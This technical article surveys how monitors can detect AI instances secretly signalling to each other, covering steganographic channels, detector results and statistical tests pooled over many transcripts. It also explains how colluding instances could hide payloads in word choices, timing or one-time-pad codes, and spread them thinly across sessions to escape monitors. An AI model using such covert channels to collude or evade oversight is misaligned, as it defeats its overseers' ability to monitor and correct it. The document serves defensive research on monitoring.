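# Detecting hidden signalling between AI instances with statistics pooled over many transcripts

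## Hidden messages between AI instances and what a monitor sees

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside innocent-looking material so that an observer doesn't suspect there is one. Encryption, by contrast, makes a message unreadable but does not hide that it exists. Steganalysis is the practice of detecting whether a text, image or recording carries a hidden message, with or without decoding it. *Provably Secure Steganography*, by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, mentions stories of secrets hidden in love letters, for instance by using the first character of each sentence to spell them out.

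Organisations now run many copies of a large language model side by side. Each copy, called an instance, has its own prompt and history, and the instances exchange messages while they process documents, answer customers or write code. If two instances could hide information for each other in ordinary sentences, their overseers could read every word and still miss it. Current models show early signs of the necessary skill. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, lists such hidden messages among the ways groups of agents might escape oversight.

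### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories published the standard picture of hidden messaging in 1984. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange only letters that are readable and look harmless, so they have to make their plan where the warden can see it.

Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, was concerned with arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report the number of missiles but not their locations. Each side had to consider how the other's equipment might secretly send the forbidden information. In the simplest method Simmons describes, every message has two valid encrypted forms. The host country decrypts whichever form arrives and finds exactly the message it expected. The intended receiver decrypts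 it too, but also notes which form arrived, and so learns one extra bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question.

In the AI version, the prisoners are two AI instances and the warden is a monitor, a person or program that reads transcripts and decides whether a hidden channel is in use. A transcript is the logged text of one task or conversation, including messages and tool calls. Cover text is ordinary text, stegotext is text with information hidden in it, and the payload is that information. The key is whatever the sender and receiver share that the monitor lacks, and it may be a secret number, a convention or an instruction.

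Unlike prisoners, who must agree on a key before they are locked up, AI instances may not need to agree on one in advance. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) distinguishes between what an agent knows from its prompt and what it knows from its trained parameters. Two instances of one model share all of the second kind of knowledge, so when faced with the same situation, they may choose the same obvious convention without discussing it.

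What a monitor can see also depends on who runs the agents. A company that runs every agent can read their prompts and inspect the models' internal workings. For settings where agents from different companies interact, *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) assumes that the monitor sees only messages, tool calls and their timing, often for only some of the agents.

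### Where ordinary text has room for a message

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026, *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*). The software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. After "Trading looks", a model might give "steady" and "stable" a probability of 0.4 each and spread the remaining 0.2 over all other tokens.

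An instance can signal yes or no to another by writing "steady" for yes and "stable" for no. Both words are likely in that position, so neither would look suspicious. The synonyms play the same role as Simmons's pair of encrypted forms. If yes and no come up equally often, the two words also keep their usual frequencies. The instance doesn't need access to the sampling software, because an instruction in its prompt is enough to shift the probabilities.

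Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor of language models, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. A branching factor of 8 is equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely tokens, so a hidden code that preserves the model's token probabilities can carry at most three bits per token. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of some outputs it fell from 12 to 1.2, which lowers the limit from about 3.6 bits per token to about 0.26.

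An assistant's prose therefore leaves little room for hidden information, and an unlikely word stands out more in it than in a base model's output. Still, at 0.26 bits per token, a 200-token message could hold about 50 bits.

### A one-letter code

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) used a much smaller payload in a simulated market. Two sellers, A and B, trade alongside competitors. Both have a private instruction that B should hold its asking price if a message from A starts with S and lower it if the message starts with L. A might then post "Steady demand again today" or "Little change in demand today". B reads the first letter as an order about its price, while the competitors and the monitor see only a bland remark about the market.

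The payload is one bit, and the key is the private instruction. A monitor that sees only that one message cannot tell whether it carries a signal, since every sentence has to start with some letter.

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that leaking even one bit may be harmful. It starts from an example that the computer scientist Butler Lampson gave in 1973, in which a program that handles a customer's confidential data also draws up the bill and can hide some of the data in the exact amount. An ordinary program has no reason to pick the most damaging fragment, but two capable agents with the same background knowledge can each work out which single fact would hurt the customer most, such as whether they are likely to default on a loan. The bill then has to carry only a yes or a no. A monitor therefore cannot dismiss a channel just because it is slow,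 and the slowest channels also disturb the text least.

### Kinds of channel and kinds of code

The first letter is a wording channel, meaning that it carries information in how something is said. Choices between synonyms, punctuation marks or sentence orders work the same way, and rewording the message tends to destroy the signal. In *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, Anderson describes a wartime postal censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram. The reply, "is father dead or deceased?", suggested that the original word had carried a hidden meaning.

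In a meaning channel, the information lies in the choice of what to say. Suppose A talks about the weather when B should hold and about shipping when B should lower. The signal would survive even if a censor rephrased every remark, and all of the remarks could be true.

Other channels lie outside the text, so counting words would not detect them. Hopper and colleagues point out that two people could communicate through the timing of their emails, regardless of the content. Ghanem gives the example of supplier agents in a procurement auction that coordinate through the timing of their bids or the order of their queries.

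In any of these channels, the code can be fixed or context-dependent. In a fixed code, a feature always has the same meaning, so S means "hold" in every message A sends. In a context-dependent code, the meaning changes with the surrounding text or the key. For example, S might mean "hold" in even-numbered hours and "lower" in odd-numbered ones.

The extreme case uses a one-time pad, a list of random bits that the sender and receiver share, using each bit once. S means "hold" when the next bit is 0 and "lower" when it is 1. Over many messages, B is then no more likely to hold its price after an S than after an L, so an observer without the list finds no link between letter and price. According to Motwani and colleagues, a statistical test can detect the use of a codebook but not the use of a scheme built on a one-time pad.

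### Collusion with and without hidden messages

Collusion here means two or more instances secretly coordinating against their overseer's interests. Words such as "secretly" describe behaviour and its effects, without implying human-like intent. Hidden signalling is one way to reach the outcome an overseer fears, and Denamganaï distinguishes it from two others.

Sellers may agree on a price in plain words, which anyone who reads the messages can spot without steganalysis. Their incentives may also keep prices high without any agreement. If A and B both earn a bonus on their combined profit, each may keep its price up while their messages stay neutral. Those messages carry no payload, so a search for one will fail however good the statistics are, and a clean result doesn't show whether prices are fair.

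Oversight can make secret collusion attractive. Motwani and colleagues show this with an agent whose objective has two parts, a main goal and a penalty for breaking the rules. Suppose honest trading earns 5, collusion of either sort earns 8, and getting caught costs 10. Honest trading then scores 5, open collusion scores −2, and secret collusion scores 8 if it goes unnoticed. Training to increase the score will then favour secret collusion, even if nobody designed the agents to deceive. If a monitor catches secret collusion often enough, honest trading scores higher on average.

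### Detection as a choice between two hypotheses

*An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) treats the task of the monitor, or warden, as a statistical decision. The monitor must judge whether a message came from the distribution of innocent cover text or the distribution of stegotext, and can err by accusing an innocent sender or by missing a guilty one.

The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the monitor flags. If it flags 10 of 1,000 innocent transcripts, the rate is 1%. Ghanem asks for detectors that stay at 1% or even 0.1%. The true-positive rate is the share of guilty cases that the monitor flags. If it flags 30 of 50, the rate is 60%. Lowering the monitor's threshold for suspicion generally raises both rates, so either one means little without the other.

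AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a random guilty case higher than a random innocent one, counting ties as half. If two guilty transcripts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two innocent ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the guilty transcript scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.0.

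These figures all describe a particular detector. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler, and also known as relative entropy) describes the problem that every detector faces, because it measures how far one distribution lies from the other. Suppose that innocent sellers open with S and with L equally often, while a colluding seller opens with S 60% of the time. The divergence is

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.03 bits per message.

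The divergence would be zero if the two distributions were identical. Cachin proved that it limits how well any monitor can tell them apart. At 0.03 bits, a monitor that never accuses an innocent seller must miss at least 98% of the colluding seller's messages if it judges each message on its own. The first letter of one message can give an AUROC of at most 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

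All of this assumes that the monitor knows what innocent text looks like. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption is circular for the written reasoning of language models, because someone must be able to recognise innocent examples before collecting them.

### From one message to thousands

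One message isn't enough to expose the colluding seller who opens with S 60% of the time. Over 1,000 messages, that seller would use S about 600 times, while an innocent one would use it about 500 times, and chance almost never produces a gap that wide. Anderson made the general point that the more text wardens collect, the better they can estimate its statistics, and the less the prisoners can safely hide in each piece. A pooled test combines evidence from many transcripts into one decision.

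AI deployments suit this approach better than prisons did. A warden had a limited number of letters from two people with their own habits. An organisation that automates a routine job, such as the claims-processing pipeline that Reid and colleagues use as an example, may run one model with nearly the same instructions on case after case. The software that connects the agents can log every message and tool call. Two transcripts from such a system differ mainly because the cases differ and the model draws its tokens at random, so they are far easier to compare than letters from two strangers. The operator can also rerun a logged prompt on a fresh instance.

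Colluding instances could respond by dividing one payload over many sessions, so that each session holds very little of it. Ghanem describes this evasion and reports that current detection methods largely miss it. The natural answer is to pool transcripts, but pooling helps only if the code shifts the text in the same way from one transcript to the next. A code that leaves the distribution of text unchanged has a divergence of zero, however many transcripts are pooled. The question is whether a monitor who pools thousands of transcripts can find a channel that no single message reveals, given the codes that AI instances could realistically use and the logs that their operators actually have.

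## Judging each message on its own

The most direct way to find hidden text is to examine each message as it arrives and decide whether it carries a payload. This can work because hiding information usually distorts the text. A sender who has to encode particular bits cannot always write the word that would have come naturally, and a good enough reader may notice. A monitor that can do this can block a message before the receiver acts on it. It needs no archive of past messages, and a sender cannot escape it just by changing the code every time.

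### How a detector learns the difference

Researchers usually treat linguistic steganalysis, the steganalysis of text, as a classification task. They collect cover texts, produce stegotexts with a known hiding scheme, and label both. They then train a classifier, which scores each text and flags it if the score passes a threshold. In use, the classifier receives a single new text, without the key or an innocent version to compare it with.

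Some hiding schemes reuse Huffman coding, a data-compression method, which can distort how often words appear. Suppose a language model gives four candidate words the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Huffman coding assigns them the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111, and the sender writes whichever word's code matches the next secret bits. If those bits are random, the words appear with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so the most likely word appears 50% of the time instead of 40%. A single word choice is not proof of hidden signalling, but similar distortions recur throughout the text, and a classifier can learn to recognise them.

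Early detectors relied on features that researchers designed by hand, such as how strongly certain words go together. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) explain in *State-of-the-art Advances of Deep-learning Linguistic Steganalysis Research* that these methods struggled to measure the traces left by schemes that generate new text, so the field turned to neural networks that find useful features themselves. The first were recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. Later detectors built on BERT, a language model released by Google in 2018 that had already learned the patterns of ordinary writing from large amounts of text. The newest detectors adapt large language models.

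In *Linguistic Steganalysis via LLMs* (2024), Tang, Wang and colleagues ran detectors from each of these generations on the same texts. Half of the texts carried a payload, so guessing would score 50%.

| Type of detector | Older scheme, 5 bits per word | Newer scheme, 1 bit per word |
|---|---|---|
| Simple feed-forward network (FCN) | 57.6% | 52.4% |
| Recurrent and convolutional network (R-BiLSTM-C) | 64.5% | 63.8% |
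| BERT-based (SeSy) | 92.5% | 66.5% |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned (LSGC) | 97.4% | 70.9% |

The first column gives the strongest support for judging messages one at a time, because a better network detected texts that a simple one could barely distinguish from ordinary text. The second column is less encouraging. In those tests, a large language model wrote the stegotext and hid a fifth as much information in each word, and the same Llama 2 detector misclassified nearly three texts in ten.

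### What the standard tests measure

The survey by Yan and colleagues counts 60 detection methods, all based on neural networks and published since 2019. Only five use large language models, all from 2024 or later. Designers of hiding schemes most often test them against five detectors from 2019 and 2020, so a scheme reported to escape detection has often escaped only fairly weak detectors.

The usual test data have the opposite problem: they can make detection look easier than it is. Of the 60 methods, 46 were tried on a collection of tweets from 2009 and 43 on film reviews from 2011. The cover texts are usually sentences from these collections, and a language model produces the stegotexts by continuing the openings of those sentences. A classifier can therefore score well by telling human writing from machine writing, without finding any trace of a payload. This would not help a company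 that runs AI agents, because the agents' innocent messages are machine-written too.

*STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) removed the shortcut by taking covers and stegotexts from the same two language models. Its detector combines 17 measurements of each response, most of them based on the probabilities that two other language models assign to its words. In one of the channels tested, a secret key splits the eight most likely tokens at each step into a group for 0 and a group for 1, and the sender picks a token from the group that matches the next bit. This hides one bit per token in responses of roughly 64 or 256 tokens. On topics absent from its training data, the detector distinguished these responses from responses with no hidden message with an AUROC of 0.986. At a threshold that flagged one of 104 responses with no hidden message, it caught 51 of the 104 that had one.

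A single message can reveal a hidden channel even when the same model writes both the ordinary text and the text carrying the signal. But the channel here encodes a bit in every token, which often forces the sender to pass over the most likely one.

### New sources and unfamiliar codes

A detector also has to work on text unlike its training examples. In *REED*, Lei, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this with five hiding schemes: arithmetic coding, Huffman coding, ADG, Meteor and iMEC. The stegotexts averaged 10 to 23 words and held 2.5 to 5.4 bits per word, or roughly 24 to 120 bits per text. For each scheme, they fine-tuned a BERT detector on 10,000 covers and 10,000 stegotexts from one source (tweets, film reviews or news) and tested it on 2,000 texts from another. The hiding scheme was the same in training and testing, so only the kind of writing changed.

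Average accuracy was 70.7%, but results varied widely. With arithmetic coding, a detector trained on film reviews scored 82.9% on news, while one trained on news scored 50.1% on film reviews. The published scores imply that the second detector flagged about 13% of both stegotexts and innocent texts, so its alarms did not help tell the two apart. Even the first detector flagged about 10% of innocent texts, ten times the higher of the two limits that Ghanem sets.

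Lei and colleagues attribute such failures to the boundary that a classifier learns during training. A detector converts each text into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and the classifier learns which region of the representation space contains stegotext. Texts from a new source fall elsewhere in that space, where the old boundary may no longer separate stegotext from cover text. Lei and colleagues propose REED, which edits the representation and leaves the trained detector unchanged. It finds the direction from the average cover text to the average stegotext in the training data, then amplifies each new text's displacement along that direction before the classifier labels it.

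Average accuracy rose only slightly, from 70.7% to 71.9%. The news-to-film-reviews detector improved from 50.1% to 63.0%, but accuracy on iMEC fell from 66.8% to 64.1%. The method also needs a different strength for each hiding scheme, from 0.1 for iMEC to 5.0 for arithmetic coding, so using it for monitoring would require knowing which scheme was in use. The detectors still did better than chance on iMEC, even though that scheme aims to leave the model's own word probabilities unchanged. At least part of that success probably came from recognising machine writing, because the covers were written by people and the stegotexts by GPT-2, an early language model.

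An operator of AI agents can avoid much of the trouble with new text sources by training a detector on its own logs. Unfamiliar codes are harder to prepare for, because the colluding instances choose the code. A detector trained to recognize the distortions of Huffman coding won't necessarily react to a seller who starts messages with S. *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis* (2024) trained detectors built on large language models on one coding method and tested them on two others. They transferred better than older detectors, but a change in the source of the text remained a serious problem.

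A detector scores lower when it has to cover several codes, even if it has trained on all of them. Tang and colleagues tested six settings of the newer scheme in their comparison. Llama 2 detectors trained separately for each setting averaged 75.7%, while a single detector for all six scored 67.9%. In *STLC-KG*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a similar drop with a detector that combines a language model and a database of common-sense facts. On film reviews, it scored about 84% against each of two schemes alone and 75% against a mixture of both.

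The operator could train a detector on codes that it asks its own models to invent. This would be a sensible precaution, since the detector would recognise a wider range of codes, but detection would still depend on the training set including something close to the code that two instances actually use.

### Asking a language model to judge

A monitor can also skip the training and ask a language model whether a message looks suspicious. Anwar and colleagues call this a common, informal heuristic for detecting steganography in language models. The prompt can include examples, as in a test described by Yan and colleagues that gave ChatGPT up to 32 labelled sentences before asking about a new one. They also note that most evaluations of hiding schemes still leave out language-model judges, so there is little evidence of how well the best current models would do.

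Such a judge has an advantage over word statistics because it can follow what a message says. The stegotexts that Wang, Zhou and colleagues present include a sentence that moves from "was walking" to "will see", and another in which Steve Jobs introduces new technology at the launch of the iPhone 5, which took place after his death. They attribute these slips to the random bits that steered the choice of words. A judge might also notice an irrelevant remark or a strangely phrased request. None of this proves that a payload exists, since innocent text contains mistakes too. A careful sender can also avoid such mistakes by sending messages like "Steady demand again today".

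*Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much a model can miss even when it knows that a message is there. The researchers asked models to hide short messages in ordinary answers and then asked models to recover them. In 158 of the texts, the word lengths spelled out the message in binary, with an even number of letters for 0 and an odd number for 1. Eight words with 4, 3, 5, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 5 letters give 01110011, the standard computer code for the letter "s".

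Three models received these 158 texts along with the rule that the message was in binary. The rule did not mention word lengths. Gemini-3.5-Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude-Haiku-4.5 recovered one. Gemini had written 153 of the texts itself, which may have helped it find the pattern. When the code appeared openly as a string of hexadecimal digits, each model recovered at least 53 of 56 messages.

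The weaker readers' main problem was not knowing where to look. On a set of 72 texts that used several such patterns, instructions for extracting the hidden symbols raised Claude's score from 5 to 57 and GPT's from 16 to 30. A monitor would usually have neither those instructions nor the rule. Its task is easier in that it only has to detect a message, not decode it, but a sentence whose word lengths encode a letter can look perfectly normal.

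A model may decode a hidden message correctly without reading every symbol. Tailor and colleagues edited 58 texts so that the hidden message changed by one character, for example from "me" to "ne". Gemini returned the original message in 44 cases and the edited one in four. It seems to have filled in a likely word. A monitor that asks a model to decode a suspicious message should therefore check the answer by running the model's proposed decoding rule in an ordinary program, which will apply it exactly.

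### Short texts and small payloads

More capable readers could reduce many of these errors, but the evidence in a single message limits how accurate any reader can be. Suppose a sender chooses between two equally natural words at several points in a message. Innocent messages use the first word 50% of the time and guilty ones use it 60% of the time, the same slight bias the colluding seller had towards S. A monitor that knows these rates and sees equal numbers of innocent and guilty messages can be right at most 55% of the time if a message contains one such choice, about 63% with ten and about 84% with 100. Each choice adds only a little evidence, so a short message contains too few for a reliable judgement.

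A small payload has the same effect in a long message. Suppose the message contains 100 choices but the sender uses only ten of them for the code, in places the monitor cannot predict. The other 90 vary by chance, which hides most of the signal. A monitor that counts how often the first word appears would be right about 54% of the time.

Published results fit this pattern. Wang, Zhou and colleagues' detector, tested on arithmetic coding at 3.5 to 3.9 bits per word, scored 77% on tweets averaging nine words, 85% on film reviews of 24 words and 86% on news sentences of 30 words. The texts differ in style as well as length, so length may not explain the whole gap. In Tang and colleagues' tests, doubling the payload from one to two bits per word raised detection scores by 10 to 14 percentage points in two settings but lowered them slightly in a third.

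The clearest case is a second channel that Dimgba and Williams tested, in which the sender swaps synonyms according to a shared codebook and hides only one to four bits in a whole response. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.986 on the one-bit-per-token channel to 0.725 on this one. At the strict threshold, it caught one of 104 responses with hidden messages and wrongly flagged one of 104 without them. A looser threshold caught at least 72 but wrongly flagged 35.

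Dimgba and Williams also trained a detector solely on the synonym channel. Its AUROC was 0.738, hardly better than the general detector's, so unfamiliarity with the code does not explain the failure. A stronger language model might extract somewhat more evidence from the same responses. But a message that carries a single bit in a choice between two ordinary words may hold too little evidence for any reader, in which case the monitor can get more only by looking at other messages.

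## Adding up weak evidence over many transcripts

In *Attacks on Steganographic Systems* (1999), Andreas Westfeld and Andreas Pfitzmann described what became known as the chi-square attack, an early method that used counting to find data hidden in digital photographs.

The hiding method they attacked overwrites the last binary digit of each pixel's brightness value with one bit of the payload. This can turn a 100 into a 101 or a 101 into a 100, but it never produces a 99 or a 102, so the brightness values fall into pairs. In an ordinary photograph, the two values in a pair usually differ in frequency, with perhaps 700 pixels at 100 and 500 at 101. Overwriting the last digit of all 1,200 with random bits leaves about 600 of each.

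Every pixel still has an ordinary value, and only the counts have changed. For each pair, the attack takes the gap between one value's count and the pair's average, squares it and divides by the average. The pair above scores 100²/600, or about 16.7, before the hiding. If the counts afterwards are 590 and 610, it scores less than 0.2. The attack adds up the scores of all pairs, and an unusually small total indicates a payload. The attack works well when the payload fills much of the image. It works poorly when a short message is scattered over the image, because most pairs stay uneven.

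### How evidence accumulates

The same kind of counting works on synonyms. Suppose an innocent seller writes "steady" and "stable" equally often. Seller A uses one in five of these choices to give B an order, with a fixed code in which "steady" means "hold your price" and "stable" means "lower it". 60% of these orders are "hold". In the other four-fifths of cases, A picks either word with equal probability. "Steady" then makes up 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 52% of A's choices.

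In 20 choices, a monitor should expect 10.4 uses of "steady" from A and 10 from an innocent seller. Chance alone typically moves the count by √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 2.2. Dividing the gap of 0.4 by 2.2 gives a z-score of 0.18, far too small to notice. In 10,000 choices, the gap is 200 and the typical chance variation is 50, so z is 4. If each message contains 20 such choices, the monitor needs 500 messages to collect 10,000.

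| Choices counted | Expected "steady", innocent | Expected "steady", colluding | Chance variation | z | Colluders caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10.4 | 2.2 | 0.18 | about 2% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 520 | 16 | 1.3 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,200 | 50 | 4.0 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 52,000 | 158 | 12.6 | nearly 100% |

The log-likelihood ratio turns this into a general rule. For each choice, the monitor divides the word's probability under collusion by its probability under innocence and takes the logarithm. Each "steady" adds log₂(0.52/0.50) = +0.057 bits of evidence for collusion, and each "stable" adds log₂(0.48/0.50) = −0.059 bits. If the choices are independent, their probabilities multiply, so the logarithms add up. If the monitor knows both distributions, no other test catches more colluding senders at the same false-positive rate than comparing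 this total with a threshold.

For A, the average contribution is 0.52 × 0.057 − 0.48 × 0.059, or about 0.0012 bits per choice. This average is the KL divergence between the colluding and the innocent distribution, so the expected total after n choices is n times the divergence. For an innocent seller, the expected total falls at almost the same rate, so the gap between the two grows by about 0.0023 bits per choice. The noise grows more slowly, because the variances of independent choices add and the standard deviation of the total is the square root of their sum, here 0.058 × √n. Dividing the gap by the noise gives z = 0.04 × √n, which matches the table.

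Four times as much text therefore doubles z, and any divergence above zero eventually becomes visible.

A monitor would rarely know in advance which pair of words to count. If it tests 1,000 pairs at a 1% false-positive rate each, an innocent seller will trigger about ten false alarms on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 1%, the monitor has to raise the threshold from a z of 2.3 to about 4.3. It then needs about 22,000 choices to catch A 95% of the time, instead of 9,900. Testing a thousand times as many pairs therefore requires little more than twice the text, which is one of the best arguments for pooling.

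Repetition within a message weakens the test more. A writer who has used "steady" once may tend to use it again. If the choices within a 20-choice message have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the count is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large, and the z of 4 falls to about 2.3. The monitor then needs 2.9 times as many messages to bring z back to 4.

The monitor can also use a sequential test, which doesn't require a complete archive. The monitor updates the total after every choice and stops when it crosses an upper limit (collusion) or a lower one (innocence). With a 1% false-positive rate and a 5% chance of missing a colluder, the limits are about +6.6 and −4.3 bits. This test would catch A after about 5,200 choices on average, roughly half as many as the fixed-size test needs.

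### Scoring each object and combining the scores

Counting synonyms only finds codes that use synonyms. A more general approach is to run an existing detector on every object and combine the scores. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (2006), Andrew Ker coined the terms "batch steganography", for spreading a payload over many objects, and "pooled steganalysis", for testing the whole collection at once. Ker imagines a suspect whose computer holds thousands of pictures. If investigators test every picture with an imperfect detector, they will get many positive results even if the suspect is innocent. A pooled test checks only whether there is hidden data anywhere in the collection.

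The best way to combine the scores depends on how the sender distributes the payload. Suppose a detector's scores for innocent transcripts vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and hiding information raises a score in proportion to the payload. A sender with 1,000 transcripts could spread the payload evenly and raise every score by 0.1, or put it all in ten transcripts and raise each of those scores by 10.

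| Way of combining 1,000 scores | Payload spread over all transcripts | Payload concentrated in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | z = 3.2 | z = 3.2 |
| Number of scores above zero | z = 2.5 | z = 0.3 |
| Maximum (about 3.2 if innocent) | about 3.3 | about 11.5 |

The mean depends only on the total payload, so the sender gains nothing by concentrating it in a few transcripts or spreading it over many. Counting positive scores favours a sender that concentrates, because a score of 10 counts no more than a score of 0.1. Taking the maximum favours a sender that spreads, because it exposes the ten full transcripts at once but barely detects a thinly spread payload.

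Ker also analysed a likelihood-ratio rule that estimates both the share of objects with a payload and the amount in each. Against this rule, the sender does best to spread a very small payload as thinly as possible, but to pack a payload above a certain size into as few objects as possible. Intermediate strategies are never best. Each side's best choice therefore depends on the other's. In a 2010 talk, *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, Ker described this as a game in which neither side has a single best fixed strategy.

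The mean has another weakness that the table doesn't show, because it assumes well-behaved scores. The image detector in Ker's experiments occasionally made errors so large that the variance of its scores was effectively infinite. Enlarging the collection therefore improves the mean less. With the distribution Ker fitted, a collection 100 times as large makes the mean only about six times as precise, instead of ten times. Ker concluded that a detector built for pooling should above all avoid extreme errors.

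The experiments used 14,000 greyscale photographs and the last-digit method that Westfeld and Pfitzmann had attacked. When the payload was a thousandth of what the images could hold, pooling 100 images revealed nothing, pooling 1,000 gave poor results, and reliability rose rapidly in the trials with 4,000. Ker found that for some types of photograph, the detector's scores for innocent images were slightly too high, which a pooled test can't distinguish from a thinly spread payload. The choice of baseline therefore matters much more for a pooled test than for a single score.

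### A pooling rule that learns from examples

A monitor that doesn't know the sender's strategy can train on several possible strategies. Zakaria, Chaumont and Subsol (2019), in *Pooled Steganalysis in JPEG*, tested this with 10,000 greyscale photographs and J-UNIWARD, a method that hides data where changes to an image are least conspicuous. They used half of the images to train a detector that estimates the payload of a single image, meaning the amount of data hidden in it. They sorted the rest into "bags" of 2 to 200 images, which had either no hidden data or an average payload of 0.1 bits per coefficient (one of the numbers that a JPEG file stores in place of pixels).

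The sender distributed the payload in one of six ways. Two simply concentrated it, either by filling randomly chosen images one after another or by using only half of the bag. A third gave every image the same amount. The other three used the images' content to put more data where it would disturb the images less.

Zakaria and colleagues compared three ways for the monitor to combine the scores in a bag, which were the mean, the maximum and a learned rule. The learned rule sorts the scores into a smoothed histogram with 100 bins, and a classifier trained on all six strategies gives each bin a weight, so the rule can respond to a few very high scores or to a slight shift in all of them. They also trained a separate classifier for each strategy to see how well monitoring would work if the sender's strategy were known.

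On average over strategies and bag sizes, the learned rule's error rate was about two percentage points lower than that of the mean or the maximum, and only 0.8 points higher than that of the monitor that knew the strategy. Zakaria and colleagues trained and tested with the same six strategies and the same average payload, so this modest advantage might be smaller against a sender with a new strategy.

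Bag size mattered much more than the rule. Against a monitor that knew the strategy, both forms of concentration were almost always detectable in bags of ten or more images. The most secure strategy, which equalised the estimated detectability of every image, took more images to detect, but with 100 images the monitor's error rate was close to zero.

Concentration was the worst strategy here, although it had been the best against the likelihood-ratio rule in most of Ker's tests. The hiding methods probably explain the difference. Ker assumed that a score rises in proportion to the payload, but J-UNIWARD uses the least conspicuous places first, so a sender that fills an image has to use the conspicuous ones too. Text may behave similarly, because a message has only a few places where two words are equally natural, and a sender that needs more has to write oddly.

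### Finding the guilty sender among many

Pooling all the transcripts an organisation has logged can hide a signal instead of strengthening it. Suppose 100 sellers each make 10,000 choices between "steady" and "stable", and only one, seller A, colludes. Across all million choices, "steady" is chosen 50.02% of the time, which gives a z-score of 0.4, while A's choices alone give a z-score of 4. It is usually better to pool transcripts separately for each sender, or each pair of agents, and look for the one that stands out.

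*Steganographer Identification* (Wu, 2019) describes methods that compare senders with one another and need no examples of hidden messages. One method converts each image into a list of 274 measurements, so each sender becomes a cloud of points. It then computes the distance between each pair of clouds, in the simplest version by comparing their averages. A clustering program repeatedly merges the two closest senders or groups until two groups remain, and the smaller one is treated as suspicious.

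In the experiments Wu reports, seven senders each used a different camera and sent 50 images. One of them hid data in some of the images. When that sender used a quarter of its images, at 0.25 bits per usable coefficient, the method identified it in 90.3% of 700 trials, compared with 14% for guessing. With 30% of the images and 0.3 bits, accuracy was 99.9%, and with 200 images per sender it reached 100%. Accuracy fell sharply for smaller payloads because the differences between cameras were then larger than the traces left by the hidden data.

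Unlike clustering, outlier detection measures how suspicious a particular sender is, and researchers have applied it to 4,000 senders with 200 images each. The local outlier factor, the measure that Wu describes, compares how isolated a sender's cloud is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are. Investigators can sort senders by this factor, from most to least unusual, to decide whom to examine first. The ranking can't show whether anyone is guilty, because even a completely innocent group has a most unusual member.

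AI agents are easier to compare than photographers in one respect, because instances of one model with nearly the same instructions should differ less than seven cameras do. However, these methods assume that most senders are innocent. Motwani and colleagues consider it possible that all instances of a model arrive at the same convention because they share their training. Every sender would then shift in the same direction, and none would stand out.

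### The square root law

Zakaria and colleagues used the same payload per image in every bag, so the total payload grew in proportion to the number of images and detection became nearly certain. A sender that wants to stay hidden has to put less in each object as the collection grows. Under the square root law, when hiding is imperfect, the total payload a sender can hide at a constant risk grows only as the square root of the number of objects.

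The law follows from the synonym example. Suppose A uses a share β of its choices to send orders, and 60% of those orders are still "hold". The frequency of "steady" is then 0.5 + 0.1β, and after n choices z = 0.2 × β × √n. If A accepts a z of 1, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would catch it about 9% of the time. β can then be at most 5/√n, so at most βn = 5√n choices can carry an order.

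| Choices in the log | Choices that can carry an order at z = 1 | Share of all choices |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% |

With a hundred times as much text, A can safely send only ten times as many orders, so the share of the text it can safely use shrinks towards zero as the amount of text grows.

Filler (2011), in *Imperfect Stegosystems*, derives the general version. Suppose a cover consists of n independent choices with two options, and an innocent writer picks the first option with probability p. The sender replaces a share β of them with choices that have a different probability, q. For small β, the KL divergence between innocent and altered text, here with natural logarithms, is approximately

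n × β² × (p − q)² / (2p(1 − p)).

Because the evidence per choice is proportional to β², halving β halves the payload but cuts that evidence to a quarter. If nβ² grows without limit as the text gets longer, a monitor that simply counts can make both error rates arbitrarily small. If nβ² shrinks to zero, so does the divergence, and by Cachin's result no test can do much better than guessing. The boundary lies where β is proportional to 1/√n, which makes the payload βn proportional to √n.

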